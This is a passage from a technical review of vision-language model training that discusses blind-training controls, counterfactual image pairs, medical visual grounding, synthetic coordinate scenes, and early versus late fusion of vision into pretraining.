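| With captions | 34.6% | 72% | 10.5% |
| Without images | 31.2% | 57% | 11.2% |
| With grey canvases | 29.9% | 52% | 10.0% |

Training with grey canvases produced about half the improvement of training with real diagrams. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the share was 78% (95% interval: 64% to 92%).

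The image-removal test would not have revealed this, because every trained model lost most of its gain when the diagrams were missing. The models used the diagrams during the test but had not needed them in training to learn whatever raised their scores. They may have learned to state answers in the required format, but that cannot be the main explanation, because training with grey canvases still produced 51% of the full gain on the 497 problems for which the untrained model already gave a readable answer.

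Ye and colleagues used counterfactual pairs of plots to see which skills had improved. When the point was marked, pair accuracy at reading its value rose by 14.3 percentage points after training with diagrams and by 13.8 after training with grey canvases. When the question only named the point, so the model had to find it first, pair accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points with diagrams and fell by 2.8 with grey canvases.

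*SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in physics. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on tests with normal images even when every training image was masked. Further experiments that deleted text or varied how much of each image was masked suggested that the gains came from clues in the wording and regularities in the dataset.

The benchmark presents each problem in four forms, each moving more information from the text into the image. Average accuracy across 15 models was 49% with text alone, 46% when a diagram showed the structure (such as the layout of a circuit), 39% when the diagram also contained the quantities, and 36% when the whole problem was an image. Students scored between 54% and 60% on all four forms. Blind training raised the models' accuracy but did not reliably close their gaps between forms.

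### Losing a visual skill while scores rise

Real images in training do not guarantee that a model keeps the visual skills it had. Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model on Geometry3K for 400 steps, always with the real diagrams, and tracked its pair accuracy at locating named points:

| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Named points, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Named points, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
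| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 45.0% | 49.6% | 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 40.7% | 45.3% | 41.3% |

By the end, the models from both runs were far better at geometry problems than the untrained model but worse at locating points. It is unclear why they got worse at this. Geometry accuracy was also falling in the second half of training, so the models may have been deteriorating more generally. These runs also differed from the 100-step runs in several ways, including training the vision encoder, which was frozen in the 100-step runs. Larger models may not get worse at locating points, since 100 steps with real diagrams improved the 7-billion-parameter model's pair accuracy on this task by 3.5 points.

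Each of the three shorter runs with grey canvases failed on 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of them were the same in all three. The wrong answers were nearly always the same too, most often 1 where the correct answer was −1. Models trained with real diagrams repeated many of these errors, so the training images cannot be the cause. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened mistakes the untrained model was already prone to.

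### Medical questions with the wrong image

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether RLVR makes a model less dependent on medical images. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained on text-only medical questions and one trained on medical questions with images. Each version answered 400 questions from four benchmarks with the correct image, a blank image and a random image from the same benchmark.

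| Version | Correct image | Blank image | Random image | Answers changed by the random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Text-only RLVR | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Image-text RLVR | 58.8% | 46.2% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that RLVR improved accuracy while weakening visual grounding. They take the last column to mean that the image-text version ignored the image in 60% of its answers. But an unchanged answer is weak evidence of this, because two random images often have the same correct answer. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, even a perfect model would change its answer only half the time.

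Results on one benchmark, VQA-RAD, show how misleading this measure can be. Image-text training reduced the share of changed answers from 43% to 29% but raised accuracy with the correct image from 54% to 63%. If all 100 questions were yes-or-no questions, then before training the correct image helped on 26 questions and hurt on 17, compared with a random image. After training, it helped on 23 and hurt on 6. Most of the lost sensitivity would then have been harmful.

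PMC-VQA provides better evidence for this conclusion. Image-text training raised accuracy on PMC-VQA from 50% to 57% with the correct image, but from 29% to 48% with a blank one. The training questions came from the same dataset, so the model had probably learned regularities in their wording.

The text-only version's training questions came from a different dataset, so it is not a blind-training control. *MedVLThinker* (2025), which produced both trained versions, found that text-only training generalised better and attributed this to the quality of the image-text data. Zafar and colleagues' most surprising result is that the text-only version did better on PathVQA with random images (65%) than with the correct ones (56%), but this could be due to chance because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

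The models' explanations did not reliably reflect what they used to answer. The image-text version described something visual in 70% of its responses, and in 61% of those cases its answer was the same with a random image. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* gives an example in which the models were asked whether a liver was normal, but the image was a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. The text-only version noted that a chest X-ray was unsuitable for judging the liver, then described the liver as normal anyway. The image-text version declined to give a definite answer.

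### Making the image necessary and the task learnable

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produces correct answers. Ye and colleagues therefore propose that training tasks must be learnable and must require the image for a correct answer.

Learnability matters because GRPO compares several answers to the same question. If all of them are correct or all are wrong, correctness gives the model nothing to learn from. With five answers, each correct with probability p, the chance of getting at least one correct and one wrong answer is:

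P(mixed group) = 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

This is 94% when p is 0.5 but 5% when p is 0.01. A task that requires the image is therefore of little use if the model almost never solves it even when given the image.

To measure both properties, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answers each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without it:

visual benefit = success rate with image − success rate without image

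A question meets the rule if this benefit is positive and the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong with the image.

### The coordinate scenes

Ye and colleagues built their training questions from plots of labelled points, such as the pair in which K8 is the lowest point. The question does not name the target, so the model must find the point before it can read the coordinate. As in VQA v2, two images share each question, but here a program makes the images and controls exactly what differs between them. There are three types of pair, in equal numbers:

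- **The target moves.** K8 stays the lowest point, but its x-coordinate changes.
- **The target switches.** A different point becomes the lowest.
- **The answer stays the same.** The image changes in a way that does not affect the answer.

A second question about each image asks only which point is lowest. The 720 scenes, with two images per scene and two questions per image, give 2,880 training questions. Without images, the untrained model answered correctly in 133 of 46,080 attempts (0.3%). About 93% of the questions met both conditions of the rule.

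The training used ordinary GRPO, with half of the reward for a correct answer and half for the right format. Each image in a pair was a separate training example and was rewarded separately. Unlike PAPO and SIVA-RL, the method does not compare the model's outputs for an original and an altered image.

### What the model learned

The training scenes had 8 or 12 points, and the main test used new scenes with 20. On these, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the target and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100. This accuracy includes image pairs whose answer stays the same. On the 100 pairs whose answer changes, the model got both images right in 27 before training and 79 after.

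Several control runs help explain the gain. The table gives averages over three or four runs of 30 steps each. The last column shows pair accuracy on a separate set of plots that Ye and colleagues made before creating the training data.

| Training | Finding the target | Locating a named point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 76.8% |
| Grey canvases | 39.2% | 77.2% |
| Real images with captions | 54.5% | 81.1% |
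| Real images, target named | 70.7% | 92.8% |
| Real images | 74.6% | 91.3% |

Blind training produced no gain here, although it had produced most of the gain on Geometry3K for a model of this size. By itself, this result mainly confirms that the questions cannot be answered without images. The model trained on grey canvases earned almost no reward for correct answers, so it had little to learn from.

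In the run with captions, another model described each training image without knowing the question. These captions alone were enough to answer 58% of the questions about 8-point scenes and 44% of those about 12-point scenes. The model trained on both images and captions ended up with almost the same reward as the model trained on images alone, answering correctly at least 97% of the time. But when tested without captions, it had improved by only 12 points, compared with 32 for the matching runs without captions, so making the answer available in the text had removed nearly two thirds of the gain. Even when the test included captions, accuracy reached at most 65.5%.

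The run with named targets shows that the exact question matters less. In that run, the model practised reading the coordinates of named points and, separately, identifying the lowest point. It then combined the two skills almost as well as the model that had practised combining them.

The vision encoder and connector were frozen, so the language model received the same visual tokens before and after training and must have become better at using the information in them. The reward was a poor guide to this progress because it exceeded 0.97 out of 1 by step 13, while accuracy on scenes with 12 and 20 points kept improving until at least step 75.

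The improvement was specific to certain skills. After 100 steps, pair accuracy at locating named points rose from 76.8% to 94.8%, but accuracy at reading marked values in a different style of plot rose only from 67.3% to 70.7%. Counterfactual pairs are not sufficient either. When Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model on another constructed dataset, with 3,000 pairs and three kinds of question, it became 15 to 23 points better at reading marked values but no better at locating named points.

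### The cost of training only on constructed scenes

Training on the coordinate scenes alone made the model worse at ordinary questions, so Ye and colleagues mixed the scenes with questions from ViRL39K, a public collection of visual reasoning problems, and kept the total amount of training the same. The first results column is from a development set of 20-point scenes, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

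| Share of constructed questions | Finding the target | ViRL39K | MathVista | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.0% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| None | 46.0% | 54.8% | – | – |
| One third | 74.5% | 51.9% | 69.6% | 54.7% |
| Two thirds | 74.0% | 52.2% | – | – |
| All | 80.0% | 41.9% | 53.2% | 45.7% |

After training on only constructed questions, accuracy on ViRL39K fell by 9 points. Most of the drop came from multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 32.5%. None of the constructed questions are multiple-choice, so the model may have become worse at choosing an option rather than at understanding images.

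A one-third share avoided this loss and kept over 80% of the gain in finding the target. However, this mixture improved accuracy on ViRL39K by only 1.0 point, compared with 3.9 points for ordinary training alone. Each mixture was trained only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

The model learned to find points in plots, but there is little sign that the mixture made it depend more on images in ordinary questions. Retention, the share of a model's advantage over guessing that remains when images are removed, was 0.37 on MathVista before training and 0.36 after. On BLINK it was 0.25 both times.

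The experiments are also narrow in range, since all the constructed scenes are synthetic and Ye and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5-VL models. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, using supervised training. One copy of the model was trained on 20,000 questions about images of boards, and another on the same questions with the boards written out as text. On a test of locating things on the board from images, the first copy scored 100% and the second 20.8%. Training on the questions and their format was therefore not enough to do well from images, though these boards are synthetic too.

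### Finding errors and solving jigsaws

Photographs are harder to use because a program does not know everything they contain. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from detailed human-written descriptions that average 196 words. GPT-4 changes one detail, such as an object, colour or number, and the model has to find the changed phrase by comparing the description with the photograph. The reward only requires checking whether the model copied the right words.

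After GRPO training on this task, Qwen2.5-VL's average score on eight general benchmarks rose from 50.6 to 53.0 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 59.8 to 63.2 for the 72-billion-parameter version. The share of the larger model's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 26.4% to 21.0%.

The training did not improve every kind of perception. On a separate test of finding altered details, the larger model's accuracy fell from 54% to 25% for text in the image and from 28% to 17% for spatial relations. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to imbalanced training data.

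A model may be able to find some of the errors in ViCrit from the text alone. The altered phrase could contradict another part of the description or sound less natural, as in many datasets of hard negatives.

In *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by taking the answer from the image itself. They cut a photograph into nine pieces, shuffle them and train the model to give the correct order. The text contains no clues to the order, so without the image the model can only guess.

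A jigsaw with nine pieces has 362,880 possible orders, which makes learnability the main difficulty. *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025) reports that the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only 9.5% of puzzles with four pieces, where random guessing would solve 4.2%. Wu and colleagues therefore give partial credit:

reward for a partly correct order = 0.2 × (pieces in the right place / 9)

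A complete solution earns a reward of 1, and an answer that repeats or omits a piece earns 0. Without partial credit, the model failed to learn the nine-piece task.

Reinforcement learning on the puzzles improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all 13 image benchmarks, by 1.1 to 6.1 points. Its MMVP score rose from 54.7% to 60.7% and its Winoground group score from 37% to 39%. Four-piece puzzles helped less, which suggests that the gain did not come only from practising the answer format. Supervised training on the same puzzles raised the MMVP score by only 1.3 points and lowered the LISA-Grounding score from 71.9% to 66.6%.

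Other researchers have rewarded models for solving similar puzzles. *SSL4RL* (2025) includes tasks in which a model works out how far an image has been rotated or where a patch came from, and *SSL-R1* (2026) combines five visual tasks.

Ye and colleagues point out that neither ViCrit nor Visual Jigsaw measured how much of the benchmark gains came from the training images, as a blind-training control would. It is also unclear which visual skills the puzzles teach. A model could solve many jigsaws by matching colours and lines along the pieces' edges, without recognising what the photograph shows. In a video version, where the model puts clips in order, Wu and colleagues removed 5% of the frames from each end of every clip to prevent a similar shortcut.

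## When vision enters pretraining and which parameters are shared

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a model that has already learned some way to combine images and text. Researchers can also change how a model first learns to do this, by adding images earlier in pretraining or by giving visual tokens their own parameters.

### Late and early fusion

In late fusion, developers add vision to a language model that has already learned from text. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, follow the usual steps:

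1. Train a language model on text alone.
2. Take a separately trained vision encoder.
3. Freeze both and train only the connector between them, using images with captions.
4. Fine-tune on a mixture of instructions with and without images.

In early fusion, images are part of pretraining from the start or soon after. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the basic version:

1. Start with a model that has random weights.
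2. Turn each image into a list of vectors and place them in the same sequence as the text.
3. Train the model to predict the next token, counting only text tokens towards the loss.

The loss is the same in both cases, but the models differ in what they can already predict when training on images begins. If a trained language model gives "green" a probability of 0.95 in a sentence about grass, the gradient on that word's score is only 0.05. In an untrained model it is close to 1, so the image can contribute more to learning. This advantage may not last, because a model trained on images and text together will also learn that grass is usually green.

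Timing and architecture are separate choices, but the same terms are often used for both. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "early fusion" for models without separate encoders and classifies Kimi K2.5 as "mid-fusion". *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Meta and the University of Oxford, 2026) classifies Kimi K2.5 as early fusion because the model was trained on images from early on.

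### Delaying vision

The Meta and Oxford researchers tested when to introduce visual data, using models of about 2.3 billion parameters that learn to generate both text and images. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The first 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion were text only, and the rest were half text, a quarter image captioning and a quarter image generation. Even the models that saw images from the start used a frozen, pretrained vision encoder.

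After fine-tuning, the researchers tested the models on 16 benchmarks in four groups: general questions, knowledge, text and charts, and "vision-centric" skills such as counting and spatial relations. They report that the general, text-and-chart and vision-centric scores fell steeply and consistently as the text-only stage grew longer. The benefit to language levelled off between 600 and 800 billion tokens.

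A later start also means less visual data. The model that started with images received 500 billion tokens of visual data, and the one that waited for 800 billion tokens received only 100 billion. But the same paper reports a search over data mixtures, also with 1 trillion tokens each, and five of these mixtures have the same totals as the five runs in the timing experiment. For example, 800 billion text tokens followed by 200 billion mixed ones add up to 900 billion of text, 50 billion of captioning and 50 billion of generation. The table shows the scores when models received these totals mixed together from the start:

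| Matching start of vision | Text / captioning / generation (billions) | General | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Average of all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 / 250 / 250 | 47.2 | 25.4 | 44.6 | 37.0 |
| 200 billion | 600 / 200 / 200 | 44.6 | 24.8 | 43.9 | 36.6 |
| 400 billion | 700 / 150 / 150 | 48.1 | 25.2 | 46.6 | 38.1 |
| 600 billion | 800 / 100 / 100 | 45.9 | 24.0 | 45.2 | 37.0 |
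| 800 billion | 900 / 50 / 50 | 43.7 | 21.4 | 46.3 | 35.8 |

Cutting the visual data to a fifth lowered the average by only 1.2 points, and the vision-centric score rose slightly. Having less visual data could explain part of the decline on text and charts, but not a steep decline in vision-centric skills. If the two experiments otherwise used the same settings, the delay itself probably did harm.

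*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) supports this conclusion. Using text alone for the first 25 to 75% of training clearly lowered models' average score on visual questions, even though the number of image-text examples was kept the same.

### Four measures of "vision laziness"

*Towards Physics* attributes the decline to "vision laziness", in which a model that has already learned a lot from text develops its visual parameters less and relies more on language priors. To test for this, the researchers took models trained on 0 to 800 billion text tokens and trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half text and half visual data, so every model received the same amount of visual training. One set of models learned to caption images and another to generate them.

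Image tokens had their own feed-forward layers, the parts of a Transformer that process each token separately. These layers started from random weights in every run. The researchers measured:

- the size of these layers' outputs during training
- the size of the vectors for two special tokens that mark the beginning and end of an image
- the size of the visual feed-forward layers' outputs when the trained model processes an image
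- the share of attention on image tokens (from text tokens in captioning, and from other image tokens in generation).

All four measures fell as the text-only stage grew longer. But none of them shows whether the content of an image affects the answer.

The size of a layer's output is hard to interpret because these models rescale the vectors before each layer. Adding an output of size 1 to a vector of size 10 has the same effect on the next layer as adding an output of size 2, in the same direction, to a vector of size 20. If text pretraining makes the vectors smaller, the outputs can shrink too without contributing less.

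The marker tokens have a different problem. They presumably do not occur in text-only training, but that training uses weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. If weight decay applied to the tokens' vectors, a longer text-only stage could have shrunk them by itself.

Attention is also an unreliable guide. Osaka and colleagues blocked attention from answer tokens to the image without reducing accuracy. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared three late-fusion models with three "native" ones, which learn visual and language representations together. In both groups, image tokens directed much more attention to text than text tokens did to images. The difference in attention share was 0.605 for the late-fusion model Cambrian and 0.571 for the native model EVE, so the amount of attention did not clearly separate the two types. However,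 visual representations began to change earlier in native models than in late-fusion models, where they stayed close to the encoder's output through the early layers.

The main experiments in *Towards Physics* include neither an image-removal test nor a separate analysis of counterfactual pairs, so the lower visual scores could mean either that late-fusion models rely more on priors or that they read images less accurately. Counterfactual pairs could help distinguish these two explanations. A model that relied on its prior would mostly give the usual answer to the altered image, whereas one that misread images should make more varied errors.

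### The test at 13.5 billion parameters

The researchers repeated the comparison with larger models trained on 2 trillion tokens. These were mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative feed-forward layers ("experts") and use only some of them for each token. Only 1.5 billion of their 13.5 billion parameters were active at a time. The late-fusion version received no visual data for the first 60% of training. The table also includes a dense model, which used all of its 3.5 billion parameters for every token.

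| Model | Language | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Visual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, early fusion | 52.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 25.2 | 50.1 | 41.4 |
| Mixture of experts, late fusion | 51.8 | 49.9 | 37.0 | 26.2 | 49.5 | 40.7 |
| Dense, early fusion | 52.0 | 50.1 | 36.7 | 25.4 | 49.7 | 40.5 |

Late fusion lowered the visual average by only 0.8 points. Scores on knowledge questions fell the most, by 1.9 points, while scores on text and charts rose by 1.1. If the late-fusion model were neglecting images, we would expect text and chart scores to fall the most, because it is hard to guess the contents of a sign or chart without reading it.

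The paper reports keeping the total number of visual tokens the same by packing them more densely into the last 40% of training. But half of the 2 trillion training tokens is 1 trillion, and the last 40% of training has room for only 0.8 trillion. So either the late-fusion run was longer or it received less visual data. Either way, its final stage must have contained little text, which could explain the lower language and knowledge scores.

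### A study that found no visual cost

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, also kept the amounts of text and caption data fixed and changed only their timing. They modelled the loss on captions as a function of the effective amount of data:

effective caption data = caption tokens + 0.013 × text tokens

A text token was therefore worth about 1% of a caption token for predicting captions. This total does not depend on the order of the data, so their model attributes the effect of timing to how concentrated the captions are in the later stage. These are the results for a model with 1 billion parameters:

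| Captions' share of the later stage | Caption loss | Text loss | MME | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (early fusion) | 0.966 | 3.03 | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| 78% | 0.903 | 3.16 | 70.9% | 41.6% |
| 100% (latest start) | 0.871 | 5.85 | 68.4% | 42.1% |

Introducing images later in pretraining lowered the loss on captions but did not consistently change accuracy on MME and GQA, two benchmarks of questions about images. A final stage full of captions may mainly teach a model how captions are usually worded. Text ability collapsed when that stage contained no text-only data.

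This result is weaker evidence about long delays because the longest text-only stage was about 34 billion tokens, compared with 200 to 800 billion in *Towards Physics*. Liew and colleagues also tested the models without instruction fine-tuning, by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to statements about each image.

### Which parameters to share

Early fusion raises another question, which is how much of the network images and text should share. The *Towards Physics* researchers tried sharing different combinations of attention, feed-forward layers and the final normalisation layer (which rescales the vectors), and compared the results with models trained on only text or only images:

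| Shared by image and text tokens | Change in text perplexity | Change in image-generation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Attention and final normalisation | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Final normalisation only | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| None of these | about 0 | about 0 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower numbers are better in both columns. Sharing all parameters hurt both text and images. Separating the feed-forward layers while sharing attention helped both, but separating attention as well removed 79% of the benefit to text and 62% of the benefit to images.

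This experiment provides little evidence about visual grounding. To make the differences easier to see, the researchers paired ordinary text with images of a single colour, and photographs with text made of repeated letters. With ordinary text and photographs together, text perplexity was 0.075 higher than with text alone, even though the feed-forward layers were separate. Separating attention also prevented text and image tokens from attending to each other, so the loss of benefit may have come from that rather than from using separate weights. A model whose text tokens can't attend to image tokens couldn't answer questions about an image.

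The larger mixture-of-experts model scored 0.9 points higher than the dense one on the visual average, but it also had almost four times as many parameters. Only two of the 16 experts active at a time were specific to one modality. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of separating experts by modality.

Brown and colleagues tested parameter sharing on visual questions. They took a model with 1.7 billion parameters that processes image patches directly, without a vision encoder, and added 0.4 billion parameters in different places. In one version, only visual tokens use the added feed-forward layers:

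output = input + shared layer(input) + m × visual layer(input)

Here m is 1 for visual tokens and 0 for text tokens. All the models in the table used the same total training compute.

| Added parameters | Used by | Visual average | Text and charts | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.0 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
| Wider layers throughout | All tokens | 38.6 | 29.3 | 51.3 |
| Separate branch, first eight layers | All tokens | 42.3 | 30.8 | 51.2 |
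| Separate branch, first eight layers | Visual tokens | 45.0 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| Separate branch, last eight layers | Visual tokens | 35.1 | 23.3 | 49.8 |
| Vision encoder trained from scratch | Visual tokens | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 |

The added parameters helped most when only visual tokens used them and when they were placed early in the network or before it. Language scores hardly changed, so better language ability does not explain the gain. Scores improved most on text and charts, where guessing is difficult, which suggests that the models were reading the images better.

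In another comparison, Brown and colleagues gave visual tokens their own copies of all the weights in the first eight layers, including the attention weights, but still let images and text attend to each other. This worked about as well as a vision encoder trained from scratch, so separate attention weights need not be harmful as long as information can pass between the modalities.

### What text contributes to vision

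Learning more from text can improve a model's vision, despite what the term "vision laziness" might suggest. When *Towards Physics* kept visual data at 50 billion tokens and mixed in up to 200 billion text tokens, scores improved in all four groups of visual benchmarks. In the search over mixtures, raising the share of text from 10% to 70% increased the visual average from 32.7 to 38.1, even though the amount of captioning data fell by two thirds. Both results come from mixing text with visual data, so a long text-only stage may still hurt vision.

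Han and colleagues found that training on text first can also help. They trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 100 billion text tokens, then added vision to each model in the same way. More text generally led to better visual scores.

Raising the share of text about reasoning, such as code and mathematics, also improved visual scores, until that share reached about 75%. A small amount of text describing the visual world was important, but adding more brought little benefit. The researchers then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion text tokens each. The model trained on more reasoning text had an average visual score of 38.6, compared with 37.3 for the model trained on a mixture designed for language tasks.

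Part of this gain may come from better guessing. Han and colleagues use "blind visual instruction tuning", or fine-tuning without the images, to show that models can solve visual tasks through language. The model with more reasoning text improved by 2.7 points on general questions and 2.1 on text and charts, but by only 0.3 on vision-centric tasks.

### Small adapters on frozen language models

The most extreme form of late fusion keeps the language model frozen. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* trains only a connector of about 50 million parameters between a frozen vision encoder and GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. The first training stage uses conversations about images. The second uses reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that appear only as images, so the model has to read the images.

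| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 56.8% | 42.3% | 12.2% |
| BLINK, one image | 50.9% | 41.7% | 41.9% |
| BLINK, several images | 39.6% | 37.8% | 37.1% |

Adding images raised the model's MMMU-Pro score by 14.5 points to 56.8%, so a language model trained only on text can use visual information without any change to its weights. But that score overstates how much the model relies on images, because without them it kept 67% of its advantage over guessing. On BLINK questions with one image, all of its advantage over guessing came from the image.

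The experiment also suggests that a larger language model can make better use of the same encoder. With Qwen3 models, MMMU-Pro accuracy rose from 31.9% at 4 billion parameters to 45.3% at 14 billion, then levelled off. Accuracy without images stayed flat, so the improvement depended on the images.

The model's poor results with several images may reflect its training data, which never contained more than one image per example. Training the connector on 1,000 examples of matching points between images raised accuracy on BLINK's point-matching task from 26.2% to 56.4%, and raised the average on the other 13 tasks by 3.6 points. For these tests, the researchers combined each question's images into one.

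These results show that a model with late fusion can still use images. The paper does not test whether late fusion works as well as early fusion, because it includes no version of the same model trained on images from the start.

### Changing the vision encoder

Neither late nor early fusion can recover visual information that the encoder removes. If an encoder turned two different images into identical vectors, the language model would have no basis for answering questions about them differently.

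*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that CLIP encodes some visibly different photographs similarly, and introduced MMVP, a benchmark of such photographs. This is probably because CLIP's training only requires enough detail to match an image with the right caption. Training models to reconstruct their input images raised MMVP scores with a CLIP encoder still in place, so CLIP's output probably retains some distinguishing detail that models do not normally use.

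One remedy is to combine CLIP with an encoder that learned from images without text, such as DINO. If the features are joined end to end, the squared distance between two images is:

combined distance² = CLIP distance² + DINO distance²

Two images that CLIP places close together therefore stay far apart if DINO separates them. The connector still has to learn to pass this difference on to the language model.

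Cambrian uses a mixed encoder of this kind. In Zhu and Wu's tests, it scored 75.9% on MMBench, compared with 66.5% for two LLaVA models that used only CLIP. On POPE it scored 86.4%, about the same as the LLaVA models (86.4% and 87.5%). These models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the second encoder contributed.

Another option is to train a single encoder together with the language model. Brown and colleagues compared this with a CLIP-style encoder when adding vision to a language model that had already trained on 1 trillion text tokens. The CLIP-style encoder had an advantage because they did not count the computation used to pretrain it, but it still did worse than the encoder trained from scratch, mostly on text, charts and vision-centric questions. When they trained the language model from scratch too, the two encoders performed about equally well.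 Pretraining the CLIP-style encoder for longer raised its accuracy at classifying photographs from 80.4% to 84.4%, but did not improve the full model's answers to visual questions.
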